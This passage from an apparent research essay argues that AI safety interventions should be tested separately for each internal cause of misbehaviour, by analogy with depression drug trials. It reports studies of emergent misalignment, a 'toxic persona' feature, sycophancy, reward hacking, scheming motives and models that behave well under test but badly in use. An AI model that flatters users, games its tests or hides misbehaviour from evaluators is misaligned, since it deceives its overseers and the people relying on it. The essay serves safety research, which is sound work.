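The OpenAI models still differed internally. Training on obviously wrong advice tended to activate features for sarcasm, while training on subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement. The model trained on insecure code had the most unusual pattern of active features and the most distinctive behavior. It was more likely to mention a desire for control and less likely to give false answers. Strengthening the toxic persona led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, so weakening it may not reduce some kinds of misbehavior.

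These findings would fit together if different training data act through different features but converge on the toxic persona. An intervention on the toxic persona could then work regardless of the data and features that led to it, as a painkiller relieves pain from many kinds of injury. If safety interventions usually act where mechanisms converge, average results across mixed groups of models will rarely be misleading. The causes of depression might also converge on one process in the brain, in which case a drug that acted on that process could be given without testing patients for a marker of inflammation.

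### Repairing the behavior with more training

The OpenAI team also tried to repair a model trained on insecure code by training it further on good answers. Its misalignment score was 0.1% after 35 training steps on secure code, and 0.5% after 35 steps on correct health advice instead. By that measure, the two treatments worked almost equally well.

After the repair, the model trained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code, the original fault, than the model trained on secure code. A test that checked only whether bad behavior had spread to other tasks would have missed this difference. Wang and colleagues suggest that unrelated good data mainly stops the bad behavior from spreading, while good data on the original task also reverses what the model first learned.

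*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) also reports evidence that training can reverse this kind of misalignment even when the new data doesn't match the original data. If that holds generally, developers could repair a model without knowing how it went wrong. But Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained models back and forth between good and bad behavior and found that most of the apparent rapid repair disappeared when they controlled for answer length. Earlier researchers may therefore have overestimated how easily good data repairs a model. Rao and colleagues also found that some previously reported internal signs of misalignment didn't consistently track behavior during training. They did not test the toxic persona feature, but their result is a reason to trust an internal sign only if changing it also changes the behavior.

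### Three models and their attention heads

Researchers can also look for a shared mechanism by computing a direction. They record a model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, while it processes misaligned answers and then aligned ones, and subtract one average from the other. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) used this method. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), which disputes how general the result is, reports that directions from models trained on different datasets mostly had a cosine similarity above 0.8. A value of 1 means that two directions are the same, 0 that they are unrelated and −1 that they are opposite.

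Similar directions don't prove that the same parts of the model are involved. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) therefore looked at attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They trained three copies of a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless extreme-sports advice. For each copy, they ranked 368 heads by how far each alone would push the original model toward misalignment. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three copies.

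They then replaced the output of each copy's own top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

| Training data | Misaligned answers before | After replacing top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
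| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |
| Average of the three | 43.8% | 15.5% | 43.8% |

On average, the intervention removed about two thirds of the misalignment across the three models. It removed about three quarters in the financial and sports models but only 41% in the medical model, which remained misaligned in almost a quarter of its answers. The drop was 22 points larger in the financial model than in the medical one, with a standard error of about 8 calculated from the published intervals, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A developer who saw only the average could therefore expect too much from the intervention in a medical model.

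Before trying the intervention on free-form answers, the researchers had measured how far the five heads together push the original model toward each copy's misaligned direction. From their figures, this push works out to about 22% of the full shift caused by training for the medical model, 48% for the financial model and 52% for the sports model. The five heads seem to account for less of what went wrong in the medical model, and replacing them helped that model least. A predictive marker should show this pattern, but with only three models it could easily be a coincidence.

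Haseeb and Tahir also moved the output of the three shared heads from one copy to another. If the heads do the same job in both, the transferred output should affect the second copy as much as its own output did. On a scale where 1 means full recovery of that effect, five of the six transfers scored between 0.83 and 1.19, and all five intervals included 1. The transfer from the medical model to the financial one scored 0.59 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.81). The shared heads are largely interchangeable, but the medical model again differs slightly from the others.

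The experiment is small. Its main results come from nine prompts and one training run per dataset, and the fixed answers in the transfer test come from the medical model. All three datasets also contain bad advice in reply to a person's question, and models trained on such similar data might be expected to share a mechanism.

### A direction that made another model worse

Li and colleagues tested less similar data. They trained copies of the open model Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or insecure code, and compared the misaligned directions. The medical and financial directions had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the medical and insecure-code directions were essentially unrelated, with a similarity of −0.04.

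The format of the data seems to matter more than its subject. In a version of Qwen, the directions for bad medical advice and for odd tastes in art and music had a similarity of 0.80. When the researchers rewrote the same medical advice as computer code, the similarity between the directions for the two medical versions was only 0.46. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* found a comparable pattern in behavior. Misalignment spread readily between subjects when the task, such as tutoring, stayed the same, but much less readily from tutoring to a different task.

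Li and colleagues then removed a direction from the internal activity of the medical Olmo model and counted its misaligned but coherent answers.

| Direction removed from the medical model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.48% |
| Its own | 1.30% |
| The insecure-code model's | 15.28% |

Removing the model's own direction cut misalignment by about 70%, while removing the other model's direction more than tripled it. Random damage is unlikely to explain the rise, because incoherent answers didn't count. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that a safety intervention can help one model and harm another that misbehaves in a similar way.

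But Li and colleagues tried two interventions on only one model. To show that the effect of a single intervention depends on the model, they would also need to report what removing the insecure-code direction does to the insecure-code model. Suppose that model's rate also started at 4.48% but fell to 1.30%. The average over the two models would rise from 4.48% to 8.29%, and a developer would discard a method that had worked well on one of them. If the insecure-code model got worse too, the direction would be a bad target for treatment. The comparison also has no random direction as a control, and its test has only eight questions.

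The directions appear unrelated, yet the toxic persona feature was active in all of OpenAI's misaligned models, including those trained on insecure code. Differences in base models and methods may fully explain this, but both results could also be true of the same pair of models. A direction computed by subtracting averages picks up everything that differs between the two sets of answers, including their style and subject. If a shared feature makes up a fifth of the length of each direction, it adds only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to their cosine similarity. The directions would look unrelated even if that feature were an important cause of misalignment in both models. If so, removing another model's entire direction is a crude treatment, because it removes a little of the shared cause along with much else.

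Nobody has tested this by weakening a shared persona feature in the Olmo models that Li and colleagues compared. The two groups agree that models trained on insecure code differ from the others. The evidence for a common mechanism is strongest among models trained on bad advice, and weakest between those models and ones trained on code.

Li and colleagues also argue that emergent misalignment differs from playing an evil character. Models trained on bad data answered more maliciously when a prompt was closer to that data, as measured in the original model's internal activity. In four models trained on insecure code, the correlation between this distance and malice averaged −0.75. When the researchers instructed the original models to be evil, the correlation averaged −0.08, and they conclude that instructed models show no such trend.

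Across the four instructed models, the reported correlation ranged from −0.66 in Olmo to +0.69 in Gemma. The average is near zero largely because these two strong, opposite correlations cancel. In Olmo, the instructed and trained versions had almost the same correlation, so this measure provides no evidence of different mechanisms in that model.

### Equal scores and mixed causes

Models can also reach the same score by failing in different ways, as two depressed patients can have the same HAM-D total with different symptoms. *AgentFloor* (2026) compares GPT-5 with Gemma 4 26B, a much smaller open model, on tasks that require software tools. Their overall completion rates differed by 0.4 percentage points (90% confidence interval −4.0 to 5.1). On the hardest tasks, GPT-5 mostly gave up partway or made a plan without carrying it out, while Gemma tended to invent tools that didn't exist or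 run out of steps. Extra steps would probably lead Gemma to invent more tools, so it needs a different remedy, perhaps clearer templates for calling the real ones. *AgentFloor* didn't test that remedy, and it classified the failures from the models' actions, not their internal activity. These are failures of ability, not misaligned behavior, but a single completion rate would still hide how they differ.

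For sycophancy, researchers did intervene inside a model. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates agreeing with a user who is wrong, agreeing with a user who is right, and flattering the user. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) explains that in the earlier study, researchers computed a direction for each behavior and could steer each one independently. An intervention that reduced only flattery would look mediocre on a test that mixed flattery with false agreement.

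This is stronger evidence of separate mechanisms than a difference in training history, because changing one direction left the other behaviors largely unchanged. But the sycophancy experiment concerns different behaviors that share a name, which a careful evaluator could tell apart just by reading the answers. It doesn't show whether two models ever give the same false agreement for different reasons, which would be harder to detect. In the earlier example, one model lacks the right answer and the other has it but doesn't use it.

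A treatment's effect can also vary between inputs to a single model. Researchers usually compute a steering vector as the average difference between examples with and without a behavior. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) found that the effect of steering varied between inputs, and that for several concepts it failed after reasonable changes to the prompt. Some of the apparent success came from irrelevant biases in the examples.

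Averaging may be part of the problem. Suppose half the examples differ in one direction and the other half in a direction at right angles to it. The average lies at 45 degrees to both, so it matches neither. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports results consistent with this. Steering worked better when the individual differences agreed with their average, and when examples with and without the behavior formed clearly separate groups.

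Researchers can measure both properties before they steer anything, so either could serve as a predictive marker. Unlike training history, these properties describe the model's present state, which is an advantage when nobody knows how a behavior arose. Disagreement between examples could mean that they involve different mechanisms, but it could also come from noisy data or from a behavior that a single direction can't represent.

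Some developers already score interventions in a way that shows uneven results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods against ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each failure, the agents worked on one small model and had to improve its scores on three to five benchmarks together. The jailbreak benchmarks, for instance, used a string of adversarial text, a role-play character and a rewording of the request.

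Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and then takes a root. If a method closes 60% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none of it on the third, the ordinary average is 40%, but the geometric mean is zero. A method can't get a high combined score by defeating only two kinds of jailbreak.

Their results also give some reason to hope that one remedy can work on many models. For all ten failures, the chosen method still worked on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the one the agents had used. Nobody checked whether the larger model failed for the same internal reason, so the methods may work across mechanisms, or the mechanisms may have been alike. The geometric mean can't distinguish these two explanations because it combines benchmarks within one model. If a method worked on only half of a varied group of models, its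 score would depend on which model the agents started with.

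## Testing a safety intervention by internal realization

If models misbehave for different internal reasons, the result of a safety test depends on which models happen to be in it. The case for testing each internal realization separately has four steps:

1. One misaligned behavior can have several internal realizations.
2. A safety intervention changes behavior by acting on a mechanism, so it may work on one realization and fail on another.
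3. Its average effect over a test set therefore depends on how many models of each realization the set contains.
4. To predict the effect on a new model, a developer needs a separate result for each realization and a way to tell which one the new model has.

The third step follows from the formula for an average effect, but the first two are empirical and could be wrong. Models trained on similar kinds of bad advice seem to share much of their mechanism, and an intervention may act at a point where several mechanisms converge. In either case, the average would be a fair guide to the intervention's effect on each model, and there would be no need to sort the models by mechanism.

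### Who argues this way

Some safety researchers already reason this way about hidden motives. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes three kinds of motive that would produce the same behavior in training. A "fitness-seeker" seeks reward or deployment for its own sake. A "schemer" seeks deployment to gain the power to pursue some other long-term goal. A "kludge" has several narrower aims that happen to score well, such as hardcoding test answers and flattering the user. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that fitness-seekers are in many ways safer than schemers and proposes mitigations specific to them, though it calls the analysis speculative.

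*M-CARE* (Jeong, 2026) compares the label "hallucination" in AI to the physician Thomas Sydenham's 17th-century grouping of fevers by their timing. Sydenham's system put malaria, typhoid and endocarditis (an infection of the heart) together, although they need different treatments. Jeong thinks "hallucination" also groups failures that have different causes. One model may state falsehoods because its training data contained errors, and another because its instructions push it to answer even when it is unsure. More training might fix the first, while the second needs different instructions.

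Jeong also compares models to patients whose genes affect their response to a drug. In one simulated environment, changing the persona in the instructions cut a Mistral model's survival rate from 95% to 15%, while such changes hardly affected Anthropic's Haiku. The evidence for the framework is thin because only one of its 20 cases is a controlled experiment and no other group has replicated any of them. Kato, Komura and colleagues, in *Medicine for artificial intelligence* (2025), likewise propose treating AI failures as diseases that need differential diagnosis, or working out which of several diseases explains a symptom.

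The warning about averages also has precedents. Sheshadri and colleagues write that benchmarks built on one training method "risk building false confidence in tools that fail on harder targets", though they are discussing tools for auditing models, not repairing them. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that an average effect near zero can hide large benefits and harms in subgroups. The full argument, which combines these ideas and applies them to safety interventions, isn't an established position in the field.

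### Twenty models with the same fault

Suppose researchers have 20 model organisms that each confirm users' wrong answers 80% of the time. In realization A, the model's weights don't encode the right answers. In realization B, they do, but another mechanism steers the output toward agreement. An intervention that teaches the models the right answers cuts the rate to 10% in A models and leaves it at 80% in B models.

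| Test set | A models | B models | Average rate afterwards | Average fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly B | 6 | 14 | 59% | 21 points |
| Mostly A | 18 | 2 | 17% | 63 points |

With the first set, researchers may drop a method that nearly fixes A models. With the second, a developer may rely on the method to fix a B model, which will still confirm wrong answers 80% of the time. Neither average matches any model's result, because every model ends at 10% or 80%.

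Confidence intervals don't show how much the average fall depends on the mix of models tested. If the models were random draws from a larger population, the 95% interval for the average fall would run from about 6 to 36 points with the first set and from about 53 to 73 with the second. The two intervals don't overlap, although the intervention is the same. Each describes a population with the same mix as its test set, and testing more models in the same proportions would only make it narrower.

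Relying on a method that fails is usually more dangerous than dropping one that works, because a developer who thinks the fault is fixed may release the model and cut back on monitoring. Dropping a useful method loses time, but someone else can test it again. If the developer's next model is equally likely to be A or B, its expected rate of misbehavior after treatment is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 80% = 45%, not the 17% that the test suggested. A drug that fails in some patients still helps the others, but one model may serve millions of people, so a failed repair affects all of them at once.

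The order reverses if A is rare but much more harmful, and the dropped method was the only one that worked on it.

### Designing a stratified test

A better test would use the marker-stratified design from medicine. Researchers would deliberately build A and B models and report the intervention's effect on each.

Researchers should build each realization in several ways. For A, they could train some models on documents that state false facts and, for others, choose questions the models never learned to answer. For B, they could try a recipe from *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026). Africa and Mani trained models on math problems where the user offered a correct answer and the model confirmed it, to see whether the models would then confirm wrong answers too. Researchers would still have to check that a model made this way knows the right answers.

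Repeating one recipe adds much less information than trying a new one. Szablewski and colleagues retrained their cake models with the training data in three different orders, and interpretability scores changed far less than they did between training methods. If results from the same recipe have a correlation of ρ, then m models from that recipe are worth about

m ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent models. Ten models with a correlation of 0.9 are worth 10 ÷ 9.1, or about 1.1. A test with ten A models from one recipe and ten B models from another would therefore be close to a comparison of two models. *Three types of model organism*, a post that classifies such models by purpose, recommends independent construction methods for a similar reason, since a result that recurs across them is more likely to hold for real systems.

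Before treatment, the models should misbehave equally often. Otherwise a difference in starting rates could look like a difference in response, as may have happened in the London minocycline trial. Szablewski and colleagues matched their models in this way and checked the match on held-out prompts. They also found that the planted behavior appeared at an average rate of only 0.14% on unrelated prompts.

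Models that misbehave equally can still differ in other ways. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* tested several public collections of model organisms and found that most organisms followed instructions less well than the models they came from. In one organism from AuditBench, correct use of the reasoning format fell from 100% to 56%. A developer of AuditBench replied that the team had trained that set of models without reasoning, which probably explains the drop, and another commenter thought most of the evidence of damage was weak. Still, if the recipe for B damages models more than the recipe for A, an intervention might fail in B models because they learn poorly. Researchers can check for this by training both groups on an unrelated task.

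The next step is to confirm that the mechanisms differ. One way to test this is with Haseeb and Tahir's transplants of attention-head output, which should succeed between A and B models if they share a mechanism. Putting each organism's own output back into it checks that the procedure works. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) gives a reason for caution. An internal intervention restored a missing skill in 19 of 30 cases, but the paper stresses that success shows only what the intervention can do, not why the model failed on its own. A failed search likewise rules out only the interventions tried. Researchers also can't sort models by whether the intervention under test works on them, because the result would then be true by definition.

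Each model needs a control copy that gets the same amount of training on neutral data, because *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* reports that harmless extra training can erase a planted behavior. If neutral training cut misbehavior in A models from 80% to 50%, the intervention would account for 40 points of the 70-point fall measured after it.

As in drug trials, researchers should choose the marker and its cut-off before they see any results. This is less routine in AI than in medicine. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (2025) notes that machine learning conferences don't require researchers to register their plans.

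The report should give the result for every model, the average for each realization and the worst single result. If the intervention works on all n independent models of one kind, the failure rate for that kind could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at 95% confidence, which is 45% for five models, 26% for ten and 14% for twenty. Someone else should then build new models by other recipes, and the researchers should use the marker to predict which ones will respond before anyone treats them.

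Africa and Mani's own experiment comes fairly close to this design. They used seven methods to train 108 organisms further, aiming to make their answers more consistent, and reported the results by type of misbehavior. The training usually reduced emergent misalignment and reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success. But sycophancy fell in only 12–42% of runs, depending on the method, and it rose more often than it fell. An average over all the organisms would have hidden this difference. Because the experiment grouped the organisms by behavior, it doesn't show whether the same behavior responds differently when it has different causes.

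### What could serve as the marker

A useful marker has to separate A from B models even though both misbehave equally often. Training history is the easiest marker to obtain, because researchers know how they built each organism, but it doesn't reliably identify the mechanism. When a fault appears in a commercial model by accident, the developer also may not know which part of the training caused it.

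A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's internal activity. For the sycophantic models, it could test whether the right answer is present. Researchers might class a model as B if the probe recovers the right answer on at least 70% of questions. This could go wrong if the probe learned the answers from its own training examples, or if the model encodes an answer that it can't use. *Lessons from building a model organism testbed* adds that a tool meant to read a model's internals may just be detecting the misbehavior. Such a probe would give similar readings for A and B models.

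An advantage of internal features, such as the toxic persona, is that researchers can test them by steering. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) measures how entangled the features behind safe behavior are with those that identify the language of a text. This entanglement varies between models and predicts the drawbacks of safety interventions, but a developer would also need to predict the benefits.

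Africa and Mani derived a possible marker from theory. Several of their methods generate a few answers to each question, score them and train the model on the highest-scoring one. This selection makes misbehavior more common if misaligned answers tend to score higher, and rarer if they tend to score lower. Researchers can measure the relationship between misalignment and score before training. It was mostly flat, so it couldn't explain most of the changes. Much of the improvement in reward hacking and emergent misalignment came from training the models on their own answers, without any selection. A marker with a sound theoretical basis can therefore still miss the main reason a treatment works.

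The problems with CRP suggest other ways a marker can mislead. Obesity raises CRP in people whose depression may have nothing to do with inflammation, and the subject or style of a prompt could similarly activate an internal feature. In the sirukumab trial, CRP apparently dropped below the entry threshold in about a third of the patients admitted for high CRP. A reading from a model may also change with the prompts, so researchers should repeat it on a new set. Since no CRP cut-off has proved reliable across drugs, researchers should also retest a marker that works for one safety intervention before using it for another.

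Markers may also fail when the training method changes. Szablewski and colleagues used activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. The oracles pointed to the right behavior in 41.1% of judgments for directly trained models, but only 16.3% for models that had learned the behavior by imitating the directly trained ones, even though the two groups misbehaved about equally often. A cut-off chosen on directly trained models could therefore misclassify many of the imitators. The best results also required comparing the model with its version from before training, and many real models have no suitable earlier version.

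Even moderate classification errors can hide much of the difference between the groups. Suppose a test includes ten A and ten B models, and a marker classifies 80% of each type correctly. The group labeled A then contains eight A and two B models, and its average fall is 56 points instead of 70. The group labeled B falls by 14 points instead of zero. The difference between the groups shrinks from 70 points to 42, and the intervention appears to help B models slightly when it doesn't help them at all.

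An intervention can also change the marker without fixing the fault. Simvastatin lowered CRP but didn't improve mood. If developers train a model until a probe no longer detects a problem, they may have taught it to represent the same problem in a form the probe can't detect. Researchers should therefore classify models before treatment and judge success by behavior, not by the marker.

### Where the comparison with depression breaks down

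Experiments on models have a large advantage over drug trials because researchers can copy a model exactly. Nobody can observe a patient over the same six weeks both with and without a drug, so a trial estimates only average effects for groups of patients. Researchers can treat one copy of a model, leave another alone and give both the same prompts. Apart from some random variation in answers and training, the difference between the copies is the treatment's effect on that particular model.

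This weakens the parallel with the 2013 infliximab trial. In the 20-model example, researchers who listed the individual results would see, without a marker, that some falls were about 70 points and others were near zero. The average would mislead only people who didn't look at those results. Researchers would still need the marker to explain the split and to predict how a new model will respond.

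Copying also allows smaller tests. The depression example needed about 598 patients to detect an interaction. Suppose researchers treat four A and four B models, and the four largest falls are all in A models. There are 70 ways to choose four models from eight, so if model type made no difference, the chance of a perfect split in either direction would be 2/70, or about 3%. Eight models could therefore be enough if they are independent and the effect is as clear as this.

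AI researchers can also decide which models get which fault, by starting from one base model and randomly assigning a training recipe to each copy. Investigators can't randomly assign causes of depression to patients, so people with high CRP also differ from others in weight, age and much else. If a safety intervention works on only one group of copies, the recipe is the reason. But researchers control only the recipe, not the mechanism it produces, and a recipe may not work on every base model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites an attempt to reproduce emergent misalignment that found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models.

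Depression trials have the advantage in sampling. Their volunteers aren't a perfect sample of depressed people, but they do have the illness that doctors want to treat. Model organisms are not a sample of deployed models. Arcadia Alignment describes building them as deliberate sampling from the class of models with some property, including models that don't exist yet. The mix of 6 A and 14 B models therefore reflects only what the researchers chose to build. This makes the overall average even less meaningful than in a drug trial, which is a reason to report each group separately. If a share p of the models that matter are A, the expected fall is 70p points, which a reader can calculate for any p from the separate results of 70 and zero, but not from the average of 21 alone.

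Real models may also fail for reasons that no model organism has. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model, while faults that arise during ordinary training may be more diffuse. If commercial models have a third realization, C, separate results for A and B can't show whether the intervention will work on those models.

One model can contain several mechanisms, just as a patient can have more than one illness. Suppose A and B operate independently in the same model, and each produces a wrong confirmation 55% of the time on its own. The model then misbehaves in 1 − 0.45 × 0.45 of cases, or about 80%. Removing A lowers the rate by 25 points, to 55%, and removing B afterwards lowers it by 55 points, to zero. Whichever treatment comes second looks more than twice as effective, although the two mechanisms contribute equally. If both operated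 on exactly the same prompts, removing either one alone would change nothing, and researchers might wrongly conclude that it played no part. They should therefore test treatments in combination as well as separately.

Training can also change the mechanism. A model that lacked the right answers may learn them during treatment but keep agreeing with users, which would turn A into B. Its behavior might hardly change, but it would need a different remedy. Measuring the marker again after treatment could reveal the change in mechanism.

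### Is worst-case testing enough?

A strong objection is that developers care only about behavior, so they should treat a varied set of models, test them on the hardest prompts available and report the worst result. In the set with 18 A and 2 B models, the worst result is a model that still misbehaves 80% of the time, and anyone who sees it will know that the method isn't reliable, even if they know nothing about mechanisms.

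But the worst result depends on which models are in the set. If one model in ten is B and researchers choose 20 at random, there is a 12% chance that none of them is B. With five models, the chance is 59%. Varying the training recipes helps, but researchers need some evidence about mechanisms to know whether ten recipes have produced ten realizations or just one. A commenter on *Three types of model organism* argued that model organisms can demonstrate that a failure exists but can't prove that it doesn't.

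Worst-case testing can also lead developers to discard useful methods. Teaching facts fails on B models, and suppressing the agreement mechanism fails on A models that don't know the answer. Each method looks useless if judged by its worst result. Developers who understood why each one failed could choose the right method for each model or use both.

Which model is hardest to fix depends on the intervention. B models are harder to fix by teaching facts, and A models are harder to fix by suppressing agreement. Researchers who build worst-case organisms hope that these are harder to fix than any real model, but that depends on the intervention as well as the organism.

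The objection is weakest when a model can tell it is being tested. *Three types of model organism* and similar work use planted faults that researchers know how to trigger, but a real model might behave well in every test and badly in use. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues formally that no finite number of behavioral tests can settle whether such a model is aligned, even if the tests are made harder. It suggests also measuring the model's internal state. The result applies only to models that can recognize tests, and it doesn't show that today's internal measurements are good enough. In AuditBench, tools that worked through prompts found more hidden behaviors than tools that read internal activity.

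The easier the misbehavior is to trigger, therefore, the less a developer needs a marker. If a few hundred prompts reliably bring out the fault, the developer can treat a copy of the model and test it directly. A marker matters most when the fault may be hidden, but that is also when it is hardest to validate, because researchers can't check its readings against the model's behavior.
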